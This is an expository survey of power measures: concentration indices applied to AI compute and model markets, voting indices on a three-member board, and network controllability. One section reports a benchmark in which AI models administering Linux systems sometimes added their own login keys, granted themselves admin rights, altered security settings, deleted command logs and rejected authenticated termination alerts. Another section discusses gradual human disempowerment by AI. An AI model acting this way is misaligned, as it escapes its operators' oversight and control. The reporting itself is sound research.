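The weights could easily decide the ranking. Suppose a company scores 0.9 for its bases and 0.3 for its means, while a government scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the company leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If means get 60% of the weight, the government leads by 0.58 to 0.54. A weighted average also lets a high score on one entry make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, an actor with a perfect score for bases and zero for means would still get 0.5, even though resources give it no power without some means of using them.

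The designers know that a badly built index can mislead policymakers, and that earlier measures often reduced power to resources or to a single number. They would therefore publish a profile of each group, the separate entries for each pair and a written report. The separate entries seem the most useful of these, since they need no weights. The designers accept that the indicators will be imperfect, but point out that the Human Development Index drew policymakers' attention beyond income despite its simplifications.

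The choice of experts is harder to defend, because the panel would include people from the groups whose power it measures. A company's experts could favour indicators that make the company look weak, even if anonymity keeps them from dominating the discussion.

### Who has the chips and the customers

Concentration indices are much easier to calculate, because they describe only how unequally something is divided. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

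HHI = s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²

If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Competition authorities square the percentages instead, which gives 3,800 out of a possible 10,000. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives 2.6, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

The top-k share adds up the k largest shares, so the top two companies here have 80%. It is easy to understand, but the choice of k is arbitrary, and the measure ignores how the top k companies divide their total. The top-five share is 100% both for five companies with 20% each and for one company with 96% and four with 1% each, although the HHIs are 2,000 and 9,220.

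*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used in December 2025. It measures capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Estimated capacity | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
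| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

These shares give an HHI of about 2,220, not far above 2,000, the lowest possible score for five companies. But the score measures only how evenly the five divide their combined total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has roughly 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. If its share was 12.5%, the five together had 44% and contributed only about 430 points to a worldwide HHI.

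Three papers give figures for other parts of the industry: *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) for language-model services, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for cloud computing and the use of models, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) for business relationships. The HHI by country in the table follows from the two shares beside it.

| What is divided | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model services, early 2023 | OpenAI 65% | 4,558 |
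| Language-model services, early 2026 | OpenAI 34%, top four 81% | 2,086 |
| Model use on OpenRouter, by company | Largest 19% | About 1,150 |
| Model use on OpenRouter, by country | China 66%, United States 33% | About 5,400 |
| Cloud computing | Top three 63% | 1,410 |
| Relationships among AI hardware and computing organisations | Top tenth of organisations 86% | 540 |

The market for language-model services has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* now classes it as "moderately concentrated", which fits the 2010 American merger guidelines, where the threshold for high concentration was 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated.

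OpenRouter is a platform that passes requests on to many companies' models, so its figures leave out everyone who uses a company's own app. Model use on the platform looks competitive by company but highly concentrated by country. Which figure to use depends on whether the concern is one company's control over prices or one government's control over AI.

In the last row, a tenth of the 740 organisations account for 86% of the relationships, yet the HHI is as low as it would be for about 18 organisations with equal shares. These figures are consistent because 74 organisations can together account for most relationships without any one of them having a large share. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* counts relationships without regard to their size, and notes that weighting organisations by revenue would probably raise the concentration.

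Downloads of open models, which anyone can run on their own computers, have also become less concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from about 20% to more than half.

### What market shares leave out

Using a large share of computing capacity does not always bring control over it. OpenAI used more capacity than anyone else, by Epoch AI's central estimate, but it rents nearly all of it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Both developers would have almost no share if capacity were counted by ownership.

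On Emerson's account, the owners' power over these two developers depends on how easily each side could replace the other. A developer whose supplier ended its contract might not find a million spare chips elsewhere, but a supplier that had built data centres for one customer might also struggle to fill them. SpaceX's position is more complicated because it rents some of its capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

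Ownership shares can also overstate how much computing power an AI developer can use. Epoch AI points out that Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and outside cloud customers, so DeepMind can use only part of the company's total.

Ownership of chips has become more concentrated, while the market for models has become less so. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Whether power appears to be spreading or concentrating therefore depends on whether one tracks sales of AI services or ownership of chips.

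*Power and Control in Complex Networks* notes that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) and the top-k share ignore indirect ties and possible coalitions. Nor can these measures show who makes decisions inside a company, which at Anthropic depends on the class of share, or whether one holder controls the outcome despite having the same share as others. The review also describes an index by Brancaccio and colleagues that tracks indirect ownership. It gives the smallest percentage of shareholders who together hold a set amount of control, such as 80%. For the world's listed companies, it was below 2%. But the index does not show how control is divided within this group.

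Shares also add up to a fixed total, as Shapley-Shubik index values do, so no index of industry concentration would change if all AI developers gained influence over everyone else at the same rate.

### Seven models as system administrators

AI systems could also gain power themselves, for example if an agent that manages computers gave itself unapproved access. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested how often this happens by putting seven models in charge of a Linux system in a sealed test environment. In each run, a model worked through ten maintenance, configuration and security tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Each model completed ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 400 tasks per model and 2,800 overall.

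The conditions combined two changes to the instructions. One was a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and the other was a warning that people would check for shortcuts. No condition told the model to seek power. The benchmark looks for five kinds of behaviour that go beyond what a task needs:

- **Self-preservation**, such as adding its own login key so that it keeps access.
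- **Increased autonomy**, such as giving itself administrator rights while creating an account for someone else.
- **Resource acquisition**, such as collecting data it does not need.
- **Environment modification**, such as changing security settings without permission.
- **Strategic concealment**, such as deleting the record of its commands.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, judged all the results, including its own, and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these. The judge had therefore raised a false alarm in 11 of 2,760 harmless tasks, or 0.4%, and the standard correction is

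corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With a detection rate of 100%, the overall figure falls to 1.43%. The corrected rates for each model are:

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% |

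The detection rate is uncertain because the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless. They found no mistakes and assumed that there were none in the rest. If the judge had missed power-seeking in 1% of these tasks, there would be about 27 more cases and the overall rate would be 2.4%.

More than half of the cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often began the next task in the queue before anyone asked it to. Azarm and colleagues think some of this was confusion, not strategy. Grok 4 Fast had no cases, but this may be partly because it tended to give up on hard tasks after four or five turns. Across all models, the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Agents that work for days might therefore show much higher rates.

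The results also leave out what may be the most important behaviour in the study. In some runs, the researchers sent a security alert with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both treated the message as possibly fake, which is sensible for an administrator. But Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking to include resisting termination or oversight, yet score these refusals separately as "resistance to goal modification". Including them would have changed the results far more than the correction did.

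SysAdmin measures how much a model tends to seek power, not how much power it has. All seven models had the same permissions on the same kind of system, so their reachable sets were much the same, apart from differences in skill. A model that scores zero still has a great deal of power if its owner lets it run a bank's computers, while one that constantly asks for more access has little if every request fails.

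### When users hand over judgment

People can also give an AI system influence over their lives even if the system doesn't seek it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

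A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for each problem, such as a user repeatedly asking whether she is a good person or sending messages that the model wrote for her. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. No researcher read the conversations without permission.

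Anthropic summarises the rates as follows:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Handing over actions is rated moderate when a user regularly lets the model make some significant decisions, and severe when the user does so across many areas of life. About 0.9% of conversations were rated moderate or severe for actions, and about 0.5% for value judgments. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

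The researchers also looked for evidence that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018%, they found signs that people had done things they regretted. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted and later said it "wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

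The rates depend on the classifier's accuracy. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones, so the figure is weak evidence that the severe rates are accurate. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

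In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, so the problem may not be growing among users in general. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, except when they seemed to regret what they had done. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore encourage people to hand over more power.

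This idea of power differs from the formal ones. Sharma and colleagues don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. Oberman would count the driver who can no longer find her way alone as having lost power. Sharma and colleagues also don't record how often users attained their goals, which is needed to compute the floor from interaction logs. And because they examine conversations one at a time, they can't tell whether a thousand requests for help came from a thousand people or from one.

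### Why human influence over institutions needs tracking

The industry and its users could both look healthy by these measures while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well at present. One reason is that people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need human work and thought to function.
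2. AI could replace much of that work and thought. Companies and governments that refused to use it would fall behind those that did.
3. Institutions that no longer needed people would have less reason to serve them. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.
4. A loss of influence in one area would spread to others. Companies that earned most of their money from AI could spend some of it on lobbying against limits on AI.
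5. People could eventually become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

A voting index would not detect any change in power if a parliament kept its rules while AI systems came to draft its bills, advise its members and run its ministries. Each member would be pivotal as often as before, and each citizen would still have one vote. People might also get richer during this time, so income would be a poor warning sign.

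Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking human influence directly:

| System | How it depends on people | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour earns about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% | AI's share of GDP, major company decisions made mainly by AI, unsupervised spending by AI |
| Culture | People create most of it and pass it on | Share of popular content made mainly by AI, number and depth of relationships between people and AI |
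| State | People pay taxes and staff the courts, police and army | Complexity of laws, use of AI in courts, policymaking and security, effectiveness of democratic procedures |

Some of these indicators are harder to interpret than others. Laws can grow more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company might let AI make most of its purchasing decisions while its managers remain free to overrule or replace the system. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish useful assistance from a real loss of influence as an open research question. Without an answer, a rise in most of these indicators could be good or bad.

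Sharma's team, which includes two people who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If the people in the most successful teams had handed over their value judgments to AI, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appeared to be doing it. Conversation studies could help to detect this intermediate stage.

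The argument depends on assumptions about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Indicators are useful partly because people can use them without first settling whether that assumption is right.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) lists signs that institutions are losing capacity and models the loss at 8% a year. At that rate, an institution would lose half its capacity in about eight years. The paper also tries rates from 3% to 15%, at which losing half would take between 23 years and four. Its evidence comes partly from research on outsourcing. It also cites a study that found that people who relied on AI lost 10% to 15% of their skill a month. That would compound to more than 70% over a year, so the 8% rate is an assumption.

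*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human agency from 0, no meaningful influence, to 1, strong influence. It acknowledges that the score doesn't show how influence is distributed among people, so a democracy and a dictatorship whose ruler firmly controlled the AI systems could get the same score. A low score also doesn't show that the loss of influence is permanent, which would require that people had no realistic way to regain it. To assess that, a monitor would need to know whether anyone still had the authority to switch off a ministry's AI systems, and whether the ministry could still do its work without them.

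## One three-member board scored by every measure

The cases so far differ so much that it is hard to tell whether two measures give different results because they define power differently or because they were applied to different situations. A board of three people is small enough to score by hand with nearly all the measures. A has 50% of the votes, B has 30% and C has 20%, and a motion needs more than half. A alone has exactly half, as do B and C together, so a motion passes only if A and at least one other member vote yes.

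### What one vote is worth

A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member completes a winning group. A does so whenever she joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. B does so only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

The absolute Banzhaf index is the probability that a member is pivotal when the other two are each equally likely to vote yes or no, independently. A is pivotal unless both of the others vote no, so her index is 3/4. B is pivotal only if A votes yes and C votes no, so B's index is 1/4. By the same reasoning, C's index is also 1/4, even though B has 50% more votes than C.

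Dahl's subtraction gives the same numbers. The motion passes with probability 3/4 if A votes yes and 0 if A votes no, a difference of 3/4. If B votes yes, the motion passes with probability 1/2, because it then needs only A's vote. If B votes no, it needs votes from both A and C, so the probability is 1/4, and the difference for B is 1/4.

For POWER, let a member's rewards for passing and failing be separate random numbers between 0 and 1. A pivotal member gets the better of the two results, worth 2/3 on average. A member who isn't pivotal gets a result worth 1/2 on average. Being pivotal is therefore worth an extra 1/6, and

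POWER = 1/2 + (absolute Banzhaf index)/6

This gives 0.625 for A and 0.542 for each of the others. The gap looks small because someone with no vote would score 0.5. Knowing how the others will vote makes no difference, since voting for the result you prefer is always best on this board.

Basteck and Lojkine published a similar equation. In a yes-or-no vote, a pivotal voter can produce two outcomes and any other voter only one. The expected size of a voter's menu, meaning the set of outcomes they could produce, is therefore 1 plus their probability of being pivotal, which gives 1.75 for A and 1.25 each for B and C. They also prove that, if all preferences are equally likely, the expected menu size equals the number of outcomes times the chance of getting one's favourite. That chance is therefore 7/8 for A and 5/8 each for B and C.

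Goal-attainment power fits the same pattern. If the two goals are passing and failing, with no discount and ζ = 1, A's score is the logarithm of the sum of her chances of attaining each goal. She would get a motion passed with probability 3/4 if she wanted it and defeated with certainty if she didn't. These chances add up to 1.75, which is her expected menu size.

Empowerment depends on what a member can observe. If A knows the others' votes, she has 1 bit when she is pivotal and none otherwise, which averages 0.75 bits. B and C average 0.25. If she learns only whether the motion passed, a failure could be due to her own no or to two noes from her colleagues. Her empowerment is then

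log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 0.75 × 0.25<sup>1/3</sup>) = 0.558 bits

For B and C, channel capacity drops to 0.049 bits. A now scores 11 times as much as B instead of three times, because for small effects capacity grows roughly with the square of the change in probability. A is back to 0.75 bits if somebody reads out the other members' votes, even after the result. If each member's observations include minutes that record her own vote, everybody has 1 bit, since each member controls her own entry.

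| Measure | A | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik index | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Absolute Banzhaf index and Dahl's M | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| POWER | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Expected menu size | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 1 | 0.807 | 0.322 |
| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 | 0.644 | −0.300 |
| Empowerment, others' votes known | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Empowerment, others' votes unknown | 0.558 | 0.049 |

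When the votes are unknown, the chain of bounds that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved is quite tight. For A, the lower bound from goal attainment is 0.456 bits, goal revelation is 0.549 bits and empowerment is 0.558 bits. For B and C, the lower bound is 0.046 bits, and goal revelation and empowerment are both about 0.049 bits.

### Why the scores agree

A can set the probability of passing anywhere from 0 to 3/4 by voting yes, voting no or tossing a weighted coin. B and C can set it only between 1/4 and 1/2. A's range extends beyond theirs at both ends, so her seat is better for anyone who cares about the result. The dominance order therefore ranks A first without any weights, and any score that respects the order must also rank her first. Each member's Banzhaf index is the width of their range.

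The assumption about how the other members vote affects the numbers more than the choice among several of these measures does. In Straffin's second model, all members vote yes with the same randomly chosen probability. A is then pivotal with probability 2/3, and each of the others with probability 1/6. POWER becomes 0.611 for A and 0.528 for each of the others, and empowerment with known votes becomes 2/3 and 1/6 of a bit. Both measures now follow the Shapley-Shubik index.

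The agreement also depends on there being only two possible results. Suppose a board chooses among four budgets. Half the time, one member can pick any of the four, and otherwise she has no influence. A second member can always choose between two of them. If each budget's reward is again a random number between 0 and 1, the scores are:

| Measure | Any of four, half the time | One of two, always |
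|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| Empowerment, others' votes known | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected menu size | 2.5 | 2 |

POWER ranks the second member higher, the expected menu size ranks the first higher, and empowerment ranks them equal. The measures give different weight to extra options, and this difference can never appear in a yes-or-no vote.

### Hostile colleagues and allies

Against hostile colleagues, A can force a motion to fail but can't force one to pass. B can't force either result, because A can defeat anything B supports, and A and C can pass anything B opposes. C is in the same position. A's guaranteed value is therefore whatever a failed motion is worth to her, while B and C are sure only of the result they like less. This means A can secure what she wants if she opposes a motion, but can guarantee no more than B can if she supports it. Her Banzhaf index of 3/4 averages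 over both cases.

Board members may also form blocs. Naudot and colleagues describe the Owen value, which applies the Shapley-Shubik calculation first between blocs and then among the members of each bloc.

| Alliance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| B and C | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| A and B | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

B gains equally from either alliance, so the index gives B no basis for choosing between them, although one weakens A and the other leaves C with nothing.

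The simplest index in their guide compares the full group with the same group minus one member. If everybody supports a motion, only A's departure would defeat it, so A scores 1. B and C score 0 because each can replace the other, like the worm's interchangeable neurons.

None of these figures depends on who decides what the board votes on. Suppose only C can propose motions, and she proposes only those she will vote for. Every motion now needs both A and C to pass, so each of them has a Banzhaf index of 1/2 and B's is 0. Oberman interprets control of the agenda as a reduction in what other people can guarantee. That doesn't work here, because A can guarantee only failure both before and after the change. Her guaranteed value stays the same, even though her Banzhaf index falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

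### A member who copies

Suppose instead that B always copies A's vote. In the records, every motion B supported passed and every motion B opposed failed, so Dahl's subtraction gives B a power of 1.

Measuring the effect of B's vote would require setting it independently of A's, for example by having B toss a coin on a few motions. A motion would then pass with probability 1/2 when B voted yes and 1/4 when B voted no, so B's real effect is 1/4. Dahl's requirement that the act come before the response doesn't remove the error, because B's vote does come before the result.

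The records would look the same if A always copied B. Setting B's vote would then set A's too, and B really would have a power of 1. Knowing who voted first might help distinguish the two cases, but B could have persuaded A before the meeting, as the head of sales persuaded the company president in Dahl's example.

Estimating empowerment from past behaviour has the same problem. B appears to have up to 1 bit if the data leave out A's vote, but none if they include it, because B always votes the same way as A. An experiment that varied B's vote would give 0.049 bits.

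B's copying also makes A more powerful. A motion now passes exactly when A votes yes, so the effect of her vote is 1 and the effect of C's is zero. The probability that A is pivotal is still 3/4, because that calculation holds B's vote fixed when A's changes. A court judging the voting rule may want the probability that A is pivotal, but someone predicting next month's decisions needs the effect of her vote.

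### Who can divide the board

The members discuss each motion before they vote. A talks to both colleagues, but B and C don't talk to each other, so the network is a line with A in the middle. A ranks first on all the usual centrality measures. She has two links, the others have one each, and the only connection between B and C runs through her. She also ranks first on Bonacich's measure throughout its usual range, whether β is positive or negative.

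Now treat each member's opinion as a number that equals the sum of her neighbours' opinions one step earlier. Every link has a strength of 1, and nobody keeps any of her own earlier opinion. A lobbyist can push the opinion of one member. With the members in the order B, A, C, Kalman's rank test uses these columns:

| Member the lobbyist pushes | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
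| B | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| A | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |

The network is controllable from B, and by symmetry from C, but not from A. A influences B and C in the same way, so a lobbyist who works through her cannot make their positions diverge.

Even so, B is the better person to lobby only for someone who wants to set the members against each other. With three steps available, moving all three opinions by one unit takes 1.2 units of control energy through A and 2 through B. Moving B to −1 and C to 1 while leaving A at zero takes 5 units through B and is impossible through A. This advantage assumes that nobody keeps an earlier opinion. If B and C hold on to theirs at different rates, the network is controllable from A as well.

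### Two more percentage points

If A's share rises from 50% to 52%, she can decide every vote alone. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index barely changes:

| Votes of A, B and C (%) | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Absolute Banzhaf: A, B, C | Abe's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 31, 20 | 0.376 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 0.380 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 0.490 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375 |
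| 52, 28, 20 | 0.389 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, A goes from having the same power as each of the other two members to having all of it, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by 0.013. The index rises by much more from the second row to the third, although nobody's power changes.

Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, proposes an index based on winning groups instead of shares, which is in the last column. It uses only minimal winning groups, those that would lose if any member left. Pick one of these groups at random and then a random member of it. The probability of picking member i is her Deegan-Packel index:

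DP<sub>i</sub> = (1/m) Σ<sub>S</sub> 1/|S|

where m is the number of minimal winning groups and the sum covers those that contain i. Abe's index is the sum of the squares of these values, up to a constant factor. It is therefore the probability that two such picks, made independently, land on the same person. The original board has two minimal winning groups, A with B and A with C. The Deegan-Packel values are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and their squares add up to 0.375. When A has 52%, she is the only minimal winning group, and the index is 1.

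Abe wanted a single justified figure because critics of the UN Security Council can choose an index that makes its power look concentrated, while defenders can choose one that doesn't. A permanent member has 2.5 times the power of an elected one on the Deegan-Packel index, compared with 10 and 105 times on the two standard indices.

The new measure doesn't settle that argument. By its formula, power in the Council is about as concentrated as in a body of 12 equal members. Squaring the normalised Banzhaf shares instead would give seven, and squaring the Shapley-Shubik shares would give five. Abe derives the formula from axioms, but one of them requires the score to be built from an average over minimal winning groups, with equal weight on each. Someone who thinks larger winning groups matter too has no reason to accept that axiom.

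By another axiom, members who are never pivotal do not affect the index. A country where three generals rule a million powerless citizens by majority vote among themselves therefore scores 1/3, the same as a club with three equal members. Anyone using the index to monitor a country would have to report the number of powerless people separately.

### The six questions, measure by measure

| Measure | How others behave | Goals | Horizon | What scores zero | Fixed total | Data needed |
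|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | Every number of yes votes equally likely | None | One vote | Never pivotal | Yes | Voting rule |
| Absolute Banzhaf | Coin tosses | None | One vote | Never pivotal | No | Voting rule |
| Dahl's M | As observed or assumed | Only a direction | From act to response | The act changes nothing | No | Results with and without the act |
| Centrality | Not modelled | None | None | No links, for degree | No | Map of links |
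| Rank test | Nobody resists | None | As many steps as parts | Rank zero: the input affects nothing | No | Links and usually their strengths |
| Empowerment | With known probabilities | None | Chosen number of steps | Actions change nothing observable | No | Effects of each action |
| POWER | With fixed strategies | Average over many | Discount factor | Rewards of zero; having no choice can score 1/2 | No | Full model and a distribution over goals |
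| Goal-attainment power | As predicted | A list | Discount factor | Chances that add up to 1, at ζ = 1 | No | Model of everyone's behaviour and a list of goals |
| Guaranteed value | With hostility | The person's own | Discount factor | She can't secure more than a result worth zero | No | Full model and her goals |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman | Not modelled | None | None | Never quite zero | Yes, for the shares | Shares |
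| Abe's index | All minimal winning groups equally likely | None | One vote | Never quite zero | Yes, for the underlying shares | Voting rule |

A's empowerment depends on the horizon. If the board votes on ten separate motions, her Banzhaf index for each vote is still 3/4, but her empowerment over all ten is 7.5 bits when she knows the others' votes.

### Published comparisons

Few researchers have applied different kinds of measure to the same cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did so in their simulation of random environments, but only for closely related measures. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* covers far more. These are some of its ratings, from "poor" to "excellent", of how well each measure finds ultimate controllers and intermediaries in ownership chains:

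| Measure | Ultimate controllers | Intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, eigenvector and closeness centrality | Poor | Poor |
| Betweenness | Fair | Good |
| Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf, within one company | Fair | Poor |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman and top-k share | Good | Poor |
| Vitali and her co-authors' control formula | Good | Fair |
| Network Power Index | Excellent | Fair |

No measure in the review is excellent at both. The ratings are the reviewers' judgments, based on theory and earlier studies. One of them is hard to accept, because an index that barely changes when A takes complete control is not a good way to find ultimate controllers.

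The review also suggests replacing the Shapley-Shubik index with the Johnston index when tracing control through ownership chains. The Johnston index gives one point to every winning group that has an indispensable member and splits it equally among those members. On the three-member board, the members' shares of the points are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as under the Shapley-Shubik index.

*Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues) compares four measures on the same workflows, in which people or AI agents carry out a series of steps. Two are the usual voting indices, where a group wins if its members can complete the workflow. The usability index counts the steps an agent can perform and divides the credit for each among everyone able to do it. The gatekeeper index counts the steps that become possible only after a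 step the agent can perform.

One of their workflows has the same winning groups as the three-member board. The work splits into two branches, and both must be finished before the last step. Anyone can do the first and last steps, but one branch needs A and the other needs B or C.

| Worker | Usability | Gatekeeper | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.403 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
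| B and C, each | 0.299 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.167 |

The gatekeeper index misses A's monopoly completely, because it gives credit only for the step that splits the work, which anyone can do.

The measures disagree even more about a model of table football, in which defenders pass to midfielders, who pass to attackers, who shoot. For a team with four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, the usability index gives each defender 0.153 and each attacker 0.056. The Shapley-Shubik index reverses the order, giving each defender 0.052 and each attacker 0.224.

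Marino and colleagues say the defenders have high usability scores because every attack starts with them. The way the index counts attacks exaggerates this advantage. With one player in each position, the team needs all three to score, and both voting indices give each player 1/3. The usability index gives the defender 0.611, the midfielder 0.278 and the attacker 0.111. These figures match an average that includes unfinished attacks, in which the attacker has not yet touched the ball. If only complete attacks counted, the usability index would also give each player 1/3.

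With 20 players in two teams, the voting indices took tens of seconds to compute on a laptop, while the other two measures took about a second. The time for the voting indices also grew exponentially with the number of players. Marino and colleagues conclude that the indices are therefore unsuitable for real organisations. That seems too pessimistic, because an analyst could check a random sample of groups, as analysts do for companies with billions of shares.
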